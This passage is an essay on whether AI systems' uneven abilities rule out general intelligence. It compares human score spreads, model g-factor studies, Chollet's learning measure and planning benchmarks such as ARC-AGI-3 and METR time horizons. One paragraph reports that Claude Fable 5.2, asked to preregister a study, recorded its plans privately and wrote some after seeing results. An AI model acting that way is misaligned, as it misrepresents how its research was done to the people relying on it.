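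The reasoning behind the best-to-worst formula also fits data from real people fairly well. Researchers used the correlations between tests to simulate a million test-takers and predict the percentage of people who would have two or more low scores. They then compared the predictions with results from 327 healthy adults from the Baltimore and Hartford areas. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the prediction was within four percentage points of the real figure. In the other two, it was seven to nine points too high. The average correlation between the tests was only 0.35. At that correlation, the formula gives a distance of 37 IQ points between a person's best and worst scores on ten tests.

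*Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examines how each person's scores were spread across 30 measures in 327 healthy adults, probably the same adults described above. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and fewer than 5% of people had extreme scores that stood out unusually far from the rest. Most people's scores range gradually from strengths to weaknesses, and few people have even scores with one severe weakness. This matters for step 4 of the argument because critics of AI often describe its gaps as isolated, severe weaknesses of this kind.

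These tests probably understate how uneven people are in daily life. Their designers choose tasks that almost everyone can attempt, so they leave out skills such as reading Hungarian or playing the cello, on which most adults would score zero. It is unclear whether such gaps should count, since most adults could learn some Hungarian if they had to.

### Learning disorders and savants

Some people are far more uneven than this. A specific learning disorder is a lasting difficulty with a skill such as reading or arithmetic that low general ability doesn't explain. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, a study of university students with such disorders, reports gaps of as much as 50 points between a single student's scores on two broad abilities. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 in the general population, only about one person in a thousand would have a gap that large. The students also had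 no typical profile. Their verbal and nonverbal reasoning were about equal on average, but only because some students were much better at one and some at the other.

These students are good evidence for step 3, that general intelligence doesn't require competence at everything. They got into university despite severe gaps in their abilities, and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

Savants are a more extreme example but less useful to the argument, which needs people who are plainly generally intelligent, and wider gaps make that less clear. A savant has one outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday of any date in history, alongside a serious disability, often connected with autism. Defenders of current AI might compare a brilliant system with large gaps to a savant. But some savants need help with nearly everything outside their special skill, and people may reasonably hesitate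 to call such a person's abilities general.

### Putting AI on the human scale

An IQ-style score is a comparison with a sample of people, and an AI system's performance can fall outside the range of any such sample. The distance between its best and worst scores on the same tests therefore can't be reliably compared with the 33 points expected of a person.

In one common memory test, people hear a string of digits and repeat it. Suppose adults manage seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that repeated 100 digits would score 62 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 1,030. That number is meaningless because no one has established what such a score implies about a mind, but it would outweigh everything else in the model's profile. Conversely, on questions that practically everyone gets right, people's scores barely vary, so the standard deviation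 is close to zero and a single mistake can put a model extremely far below average.

Ranking the model among people avoids the absurd numbers but loses information, because a model slightly worse than the worst person gets the same rank as one that can't do the task at all. Some abilities also have no agreed test. Ilić and Gignac found no consistently used test of memory span for language models and suggested that context window size might serve as a rough substitute.

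A rough calculation is still possible for the two examples of jagged intelligence from 2025, the Mathematical Olympiad and the question about walking to the car repair shop. If one person in a million could match the AI systems' Olympiad result, and one in a hundred would give the chatbots' answer about the car, then the two performances are about seven standard deviations apart, or more than 100 IQ points. Both proportions are guesses.

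That is three times the distance expected of a person, but the comparison exaggerates how uneven AI is. The 33 points are for ten tests, whereas the Olympiad and the car are a famous success and a famous failure picked from the countless tasks that people have set for AI. If a person took a thousand tests that correlated at 0.5, the expected distance between their best and worst scores would be about 69 points. The systems that did well at the Olympiad were also not necessarily the chatbots that failed with the car, so the 100 points may not describe any one system. On these guesses, AI is still more uneven than a person, but by much less than a factor of three.

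### A general factor across AI models

Several researchers have compared AI models only with one another instead of measuring them on a human scale. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then look for a positive manifold, in which models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, at an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than is usual for people.

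Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four of CHC theory's broad abilities beneath the general factor, but they found only one narrower factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading. They suggested that the general factor was so strong because the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so chance had little effect on the scores. Because none of the tests covered spatial ability, which an IQ test normally would, they called what they had found "artificial general ability" rather than AGI.

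Later studies found the same main result. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in data from Hugging Face. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which followed the approach of Burnell and colleagues, found one that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It attributes this factor to many popular benchmarks measuring much the same thing, just as ten arithmetic tests would produce a strong general factor in people. On that explanation, the factor is weaker evidence that the models have a general ability.

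Krakauer's figure is higher still, at 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. But newer models tend to do better than older ones at everything, which inflates the correlations, just as testing five-year-olds together with fifteen-year-olds would. When he removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also found that the factor weakened from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes this to companies starting to specialise, but each group had only seven models, so the evidence for a decline is weak.

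His bolder claim is that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. After he subtracted the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. Once a model's overall level is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated, which suggests that they draw on a common ability.

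### Why a common factor doesn't make a model even

None of these studies shows that any single model has an even profile, for the same reason that g doesn't show it for people. Here are three invented models with their percentage scores on two tests:

| | Olympiad mathematics | Everyday errands |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |

The correlation is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 60 percentage points lower on errands than on mathematics. If all current models are bad at the same thing, comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

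In Ilić and Gignac's data, models averaged 74% on a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to and only 18% on school arithmetic problems, though scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69. This gap doesn't prove that the models were worse at arithmetic, because the sentence test offered two choices, so guessing would score 50%, while the arithmetic problems weren't multiple choice. To say how uneven the models were, we would need to know how people do on both tests.

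Some psychologists nevertheless identify general intelligence with the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to define AGI this way, so that both weak and strong models could show it. Krakauer writes that AI models already "exhibit general intelligence" in this sense. But a correlation across models is a property of the group, so we can't use it to determine whether GPT-6 Astra, or any other particular system, has the broad competence at issue in the dispute over AGI.

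Karpathy explained the jagged intelligence of AI partly by contrasting it with human abilities, which he said are highly correlated. But on the available tests, abilities are more highly correlated among models than among people. So if AI is more uneven than people, the reason must be that models as a group are very good at some things and very bad at others by human standards.

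## What would make a gap different in kind

Even if AI models are more uneven than any person, their gaps may still be like human gaps in every respect that matters to generality, as step 4 of the argument from human unevenness requires. Anyone who disagrees has to name a respect in which they differ, and most of the candidates come down to one of five questions:

1. Can the person or system close the gap by learning?
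2. Do many other abilities depend on the missing one?
3. Does the system fail at tasks that people find far easier than the ones it passes?
4. Does it know where it will fail?
5. Does the gap survive in new generations of systems?

We can check each of these tests by applying it to people. If a test would disqualify someone whom everyone considers generally intelligent, it can't disqualify an AI system either.

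### Whether learning can close the gap

Two English speakers who don't understand a word of Mandarin would both score zero on a Mandarin exam. If one has never studied it and the other has a brain injury that prevents them from learning any new language, the first could pass after a few years of lessons but the second never could.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gave the fullest defence of judging intelligence by this difference. Nobody is born knowing chess, he points out, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can presumably learn much else. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have built the skill in or produced it through enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, for example, learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only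 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, with four main terms. Scope is the range of tasks we care about that a system can learn to do well enough. Priors are whatever the system has at the start that helps with a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is how far the behaviour that works in the test has to differ from the simplest behaviour that would have worked during practice. If a driving test uses the only route a learner has practised, memorising the turns is enough, so the generalization difficulty is zero.

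He makes these terms exact with a measure from computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Let H(S) be the length of S, the shortest program that solves a task, and H(S | I) the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can draw on I, the learner's initial state. Then

priors = (H(S) − H(S | I)) / H(S).

If the learner starts with the whole solution, H(S | I) is zero and the priors are 1. If it starts with nothing useful, they are 0. Experience adds up similar reductions over every step of practice, and information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again. For generalization difficulty, let T be the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice:

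generalization difficulty = H(S | T, I) / H(S).

Each task then contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

weighted by how much we value the task. Chollet averages this over the possible courses of practice and over all the tasks in the scope.

Here are three invented learners who all reach the same skill at a task:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
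|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prepared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three learners would rank equally on an exam. On Chollet's measure, the slow learner is half as intelligent as the quick one because it needed so much repetition. The prepared learner comes last because its developers left it almost nothing to work out.

No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical substitute. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks avoid language and school knowledge and assume only what Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after,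 such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He considers a comparison between people and machines fair only if both have similar priors and aim at the same level of skill. By that rule, the 17 years that LeCun's learner driver had lived before the first lesson count as priors.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition presupposes a constant rate of learning. His formula doesn't strictly need one, because it fixes a level of skill and measures what it took to get there. But someone who learns quickly at first and soon stalls will score higher than a steadier learner if the level is low, and lower if it is high, so the choice of level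 can decide who counts as more intelligent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that a benchmark built around one type of puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) gives this worry some support. Three commercial models produced the right grid on 84 to 89% of ARC's original training tasks. Five further checks, labelled definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion, tested whether the models had acquired the skill behind each task, and they passed all five on only 38 to 58% of the tasks. These tasks have been public since 2019, so the models may have met some of them in training. Still, the passes tended to fall on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 passed all five checks on 47% of tasks, compared with an expected 34% if the checks were independent, so it seems to have grasped some rules thoroughly. People, too,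 often follow rules they can't state, including most of the grammar of their own language.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) rejects the learning test. Suppose a language model reliably solves one kind of problem, and someone freezes its parameters and removes all randomness. The model can no longer learn, but the paper still counts it as intelligent in that domain. Chollet would call the frozen model a "skill program", a product of intelligence that is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

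The stronger objection is that nobody would be generally intelligent if one gap that learning can't close were enough to disqualify a person. Dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, can last into adulthood despite years of good teaching. The neurologist and writer Oliver Sacks was face-blind all his life and sometimes failed to recognise his own reflection. Adults who had no musical training as young children almost never acquire absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Chollet himself observes that people are effectively unable to solve shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions.

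The test works better for learning as a whole. The injured English speaker can presumably still learn recipes, routes and the names of new neighbours, and we would hardly deny them general intelligence because they can no longer learn languages. If they could learn nothing new, it would be reasonable to doubt their general intelligence. In this form, the test measures how wide a range of things a system can learn and how efficiently. Chollet accepts that this is a matter of degree.

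### Whether other abilities depend on it

Face blindness leaves general intelligence intact partly because few other abilities depend on recognising faces. Oliver Sacks, who was face-blind, could still treat patients and write books. Dyscalculia affects more activities, since budgets, timetables and most of physics involve numbers, but a calculator can do much of the work.

Some AI gaps look similarly isolated. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* describes one blogger's informal trial in which Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, still couldn't count fingers. Even if the failure is typical, hardly any other task involves counting fingers, so it would matter only as a symptom of a wider weakness, perhaps in seeing or counting generally.

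Gaps in memory and planning are more serious candidates. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats general intelligence as a basic level of ability across all tasks, with greater ability in some. It suggests that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning skill to have much effect on society, however good it is at mathematics. That seems right, because almost any job that lasts more than a few minutes requires both.

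But it is easy to overestimate how much depends on an ability. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but she learned language by touch, from letters her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Someone who had never met a deafblind person might have expected her losses to rule out nearly every intellectual achievement. The dependence test therefore has to count only the abilities that are still missing after the person or system has tried to work around the gap.

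Critics who call a gap different in kind because other abilities depend on the missing one have to show that those abilities suffer in the system itself. Chollet recalls that in 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things that chess involves. People do use these abilities to play, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by shortcuts that had little to do with human thinking, and its success led to no wider ability. So although much of human life depends on planning, a model that plans poorly may still do well at some of the things people do by planning.

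With these two corrections, the test works well for the human cases. When someone has a severe gap but is still plainly generally intelligent, either little depends on the missing ability or the person can do what depends on it in another way.

### Whether the system fails at what people find easy

Much of the ridicule of AI concerns failures at tasks people find easy, such as the question about walking to the car repair shop. Morris and colleagues also use people as the point of comparison in their measure of jaggedness, calling a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern. They express each score as its distance from the human average in standard deviations, and suggest capping that distance at three in either direction so that one superhuman result can't outweigh everything else.

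Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tasks, which they present only as an illustration of the method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on the first version of ARC. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these distances, here 1.50. The mathematics comparison was with experts. If it had been with all adults, the model would probably have reached the limit of three standard deviations, which would raise the index to about 2.0.

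A high index shows that a model differs from people, but people can also do well at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. Oliver Sacks wrote celebrated books but struggled to recognize faces, which small children do without effort. An adult with dyscalculia may have a degree in literature but struggle to check their change. If we ranked tasks by how hard they are to program, everyone would show this pattern, because walking is harder to program than chess, yet most people walk easily and play chess badly.

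The choice of test tasks can make an AI system's gaps look different in kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way is a sensible way to find gaps, but it can't show how common they are. Failing a task that people find easy therefore doesn't by itself disqualify a system from being called generally intelligent.

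### Whether the system knows where it will fail

The historian who can't do algebra usually knows it and asks for help. AI models do this less reliably. In April 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote that people often needed expertise to find out where AI worked and where it didn't (quoted in Willison 2025). He called such systems "Jagged AGI".

Mollick returned to the subject in November 2026, after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he judges Fable to be "almost" there. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it.

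Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun without punishing the student. Fable covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But he told it that its first version, a fifteen-week course with tests, was "a brutal slog", and its next attempt was a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. The model corrected each problem in minutes, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

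Fable's attempt at original research had a similar weakness. It estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked the model to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance. But it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

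Mollick wonders whether the trouble with the Auden course was a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness of the AI. His prompt can hardly explain the first version, since he had asked for fun and got tests, but it might explain why the model ignored Auden's opinions. He also had no human-designed course to compare it with, and many lecturers have designed dull courses without noticing. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the trials a convincing demonstration of what AI can do, but he relies on Mollick's account because he couldn't afford to repeat them.

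The model did sometimes judge its own work. When asked to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it estimated that its plan had a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before anyone could find out whether the estimate was good.

People can be just as unaware of a gap. The chemist John Dalton was in his twenties before he realised that he saw colours differently from most people. Many face-blind people reach adulthood without knowing that others recognise faces at a glance. They all counted as generally intelligent before they found out, so ignorance of a particular gap doesn't disqualify anyone.

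A general inability to notice mistakes would be different in kind, because long unsupervised work depends on catching them. Fable's lapses are best treated as evidence for the dependence test. Mollick could correct the website in a few minutes because he was watching, but he would have far fewer chances to correct mistakes in a business that ran for a year on 20 minutes of his attention a month.

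### Whether the gap outlasts new models

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that in between, the scores of single models sometimes nearly doubled from one release to the next.

This record weakens at least one argument from persistence. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC tasks for large neural networks as what its theory predicted. The theory is that the design of such networks doesn't make them reason systematically, so they can only approximate systematic reasoning with added corrections. In the same month, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found leading models close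 to human level on the original ARC but much worse on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol was solving nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. Developers may merely have added better corrections, which would be consistent with the theory. But if the theory fits high scores as well as low ones, the low scores were never good evidence for it.

The gap in Morris and colleagues' example also narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro rose to 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on ARC, and the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks are weak evidence of an overall trend. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they concede that it may be limited to one period of AI development.

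A system can also match human scores while remaining less efficient than people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates that models needed roughly 20 to 40 times human effort to approach human scores on the original ARC. Chollet's formula leaves out computing effort, but he accepts that it could be added. ARC Prize had a third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, ready before models had mastered the second.

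Whether a gap persists from one model to the next is better evidence about a method of building AI than about any one system. GPT-5.6 Sol's success didn't improve o3, just as a child's talent for arithmetic doesn't cure a parent's dyscalculia. If failing these puzzles disqualified o3 in 2025, it still does. People would also do badly if judged by whether their gaps persist, because human limits, such as our difficulty with four-dimensional puzzles, hardly change from one generation to the next.

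### Which tests remain

The five tests often give different answers about the same gap. In this table, "yes" means that the gap has the feature that is supposed to make it disqualifying:

| Gap | Learning can't close it | Much else depends on it | Most people find the task easy | Its possessor may not notice | New generations still have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face blindness | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
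| Dyscalculia | often | partly | yes | rarely | yes |
| o3's failure on ARC-AGI-2 | disputed | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| Fable 5.2's lapses of taste | unclear | in long tasks | partly | yes | too early to say |

Face blindness has four of the five features, more than either AI gap clearly has, but it doesn't make anyone less than generally intelligent. We therefore can't tell whether a gap is disqualifying by counting features. Face blindness lacks the fifth feature because not much else depends on recognizing faces. Dependence is the only test that doesn't wrongly disqualify someone in the human cases, though the learning test also avoids this if we apply it to learning in general rather than to single gaps.

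Ordinary adults pass both of these tests, because they can do a great many things and can learn more. A healthy baby counts as generally intelligent only if we define general intelligence by learning, since it can do almost nothing that depends on language or planning but will learn both. A system that can do almost everything an educated adult can, but will never learn anything else, counts only if we define it by performance.

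## Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and revising it when something goes wrong. A cook plans when she starts the potatoes before the fish, and so does a family that spends a year preparing to move abroad.

Researchers can easily test short planning problems with fixed rules, because a program can check whether a plan works. In long, open-ended work, the goal is often vague, circumstances change, and no one points out that an early decision was a mistake. The leading models have improved greatly at short problems, so most of the remaining doubt about their planning concerns long ones.

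### Blocks and disks

One classic planning problem starts with three blocks on a table. Block C sits on A, and B stands by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block may move at a time. Someone who begins by trying to get A onto B will take C off, put A on B, and then have to undo that move to get B onto C. Someone who looks ahead avoids this by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

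*PlanBench* (Valmeekam 2022) presents a benchmark built from the kinds of problems used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Earlier claims that language models could plan had relied mostly on common-sense tasks. A model that gives a sensible plan for making breakfast, for example, may have worked it out or may be repeating one from its training data. The best models of the time fell well short on many of the abilities PlanBench tests, including producing a plan.

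Later models did much better. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the standard block problems, but only 52.8% when they replaced the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones. Both versions had the same logic, so a system that planned purely from the stated rules would have done equally well on both. But wording affects people too. Most people fail the psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle about which cards could break a rule concerning letters and numbers, but most solve it when the rule is about who may drink alcohol.

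In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared models that reason at length with similar models that answer straight away, using four puzzles that they could make harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers waiting to cross a river. On the easiest puzzles, the quick models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

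*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. Some of the puzzles had no solution. The models were also limited in how much they could write, and a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. One of the paper's authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but the objections are easy to check.

The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with disks, shows why length matters. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length, but the method never changes. Suppose a solver gets 99.9% of its moves right and never notices a mistake:

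| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

On a test that accepts only perfect solutions, this solver's score would collapse at around ten disks, even though its method is correct. Such failures still count somewhat against the models, because planning includes noticing mistakes and recovering from them. But we can't tell from a score of zero on a long puzzle whether a model lacks a method or just makes occasional mistakes.

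### Games without instructions

The unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leave more for the player to work out. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test how well a player explores, works out how the game behaves, decides what the goal is, and plans a route to it. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize told the models only that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win.

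The score for each completed level compares the number of actions a typical successful person needed with the number the model used, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / model actions)².

If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize ends the attempt at about that point to save money. Later levels count for more. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a player can score higher by planning before moving.

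When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median one, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised April results with 0.50%. A system could get about the same score by completing only the first of five levels in four of the 55 test games, if it matched human efficiency on those levels.

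GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. In September, Astra scored 62.7% using the same standard harness as Sol.

People often fail to finish the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's slogan, "100% solvable by humans", means only that at least two people on a panel of about ten solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. If the standard is one ordinary adult, a system can fail many of these games and still meet it.

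### Which harness describes the system

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, also reports Astra's score of 99.9% with the harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on what it could retain between moves. On the standard harness, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

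OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the harness that preserved its reasoning, far above its best result with the standard harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% describes an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But any developer can use the features that the second harness relies on, and OpenAI says it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The 99.9% figure is therefore the better measure of what people can get the system to do in these games.

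People also rely on outside aids. A traveller who writes down an itinerary has still planned her own trip, but she hasn't if a friend writes it for her, even if the trip goes well. ARC Prize co-founder Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings available to all users, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

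An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* supports his caution. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0.0%. This difference suggests that the harness supplied part of the plan for the first game, rather than just giving the model a place to write its own.

The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, although they had neither a notebook nor a way to run code. The standard harness is like testing someone who loses their train of thought after every move and has to rely on their own notes. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it isn't how people took the test. The second harness does give Astra one real advantage over people, because it can consult a far more exact record of the game than most of them could keep in their heads.

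On that harness, Astra planned very well. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. Astra's notes contained ordered plans for changing the lengths of several mechanisms on the screen. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote programs to find a way through a maze, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

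The 99.9% run was less cost-efficient, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Misreading the game

Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception was the main problem behind the low scores in March. A player who misunderstands a game can plan well and still score low, so the scores did not establish that models were bad at planning.

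In October, Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the model received the screen as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, in 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and in 6 when it could also write code. People took about 10. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in 6 actions after being told what each object did.

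Banwait ran each of these tests only once, on a single game. The briefing also stated the rules, and working them out is much of the challenge. *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perceiving the grid limits the models, because some harnesses succeeded with the same kind of input. Still, Gemini evidently could plan once it understood the game. ARC Prize noticed much the same in the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

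Some of the progress may come from training on similar games, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3 when tested on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It scored below the older Opus 4.8 on one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which is newer still. In Chollet's terms, such training would add to a model's priors, so the same score would be weaker evidence of intelligence.

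Not every AI system gets strong results, either. Banwait's own program runs a smaller, freely available model on a single graphics processor. It scored 16.53 on the hidden games in ARC Prize's competition, where programs have nine hours and no internet access. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21.

### Tasks that take hours

The typical human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they provide little evidence of how well a system can plan a week-long project.

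METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how long a task a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's original study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 15. For these two figures, the curve comes close to a simple rule:

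odds of success ≈ 59 minutes / length of the task.

The chance of success is about 80% for a 15-minute task and about 33% for a two-hour task. It would reach 99% for a task of about 36 seconds, though the curve is a crude guide at such extremes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that accumulating mistakes could explain much of the difference between the two horizons. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, an hour-long task, like a tower with many disks, would give it many chances to fail. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 15 minutes METR found.

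Horizons have since become much longer. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that. If the ratio between the two horizons had stayed the same, that model would complete a four-hour task about 80% of the time. An employer might be very pleased with that but would still have to check the work. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, so a model could do well on them and still struggle with a vaguer assignment.

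Results on tests of office and computer work are mixed. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work automation.

The scoring rule affects how well such percentages measure planning. The original OSWorld, from 2024, used scripts to check whether the computer ended up in the right state, so one wrong step could spoil an otherwise good plan. Suppose a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right 92% of the time. The system will score 43% if only a perfect result counts, but 92% if every correct step earns a point. A system that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can therefore still get a low score under the stricter rule.

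People completed only about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, so a score well below 100% isn't necessarily a gap in ability. Because version 2.0 has different tasks, we can't use that figure to judge whether Astra is as good as a person.

### Errands after a brain injury

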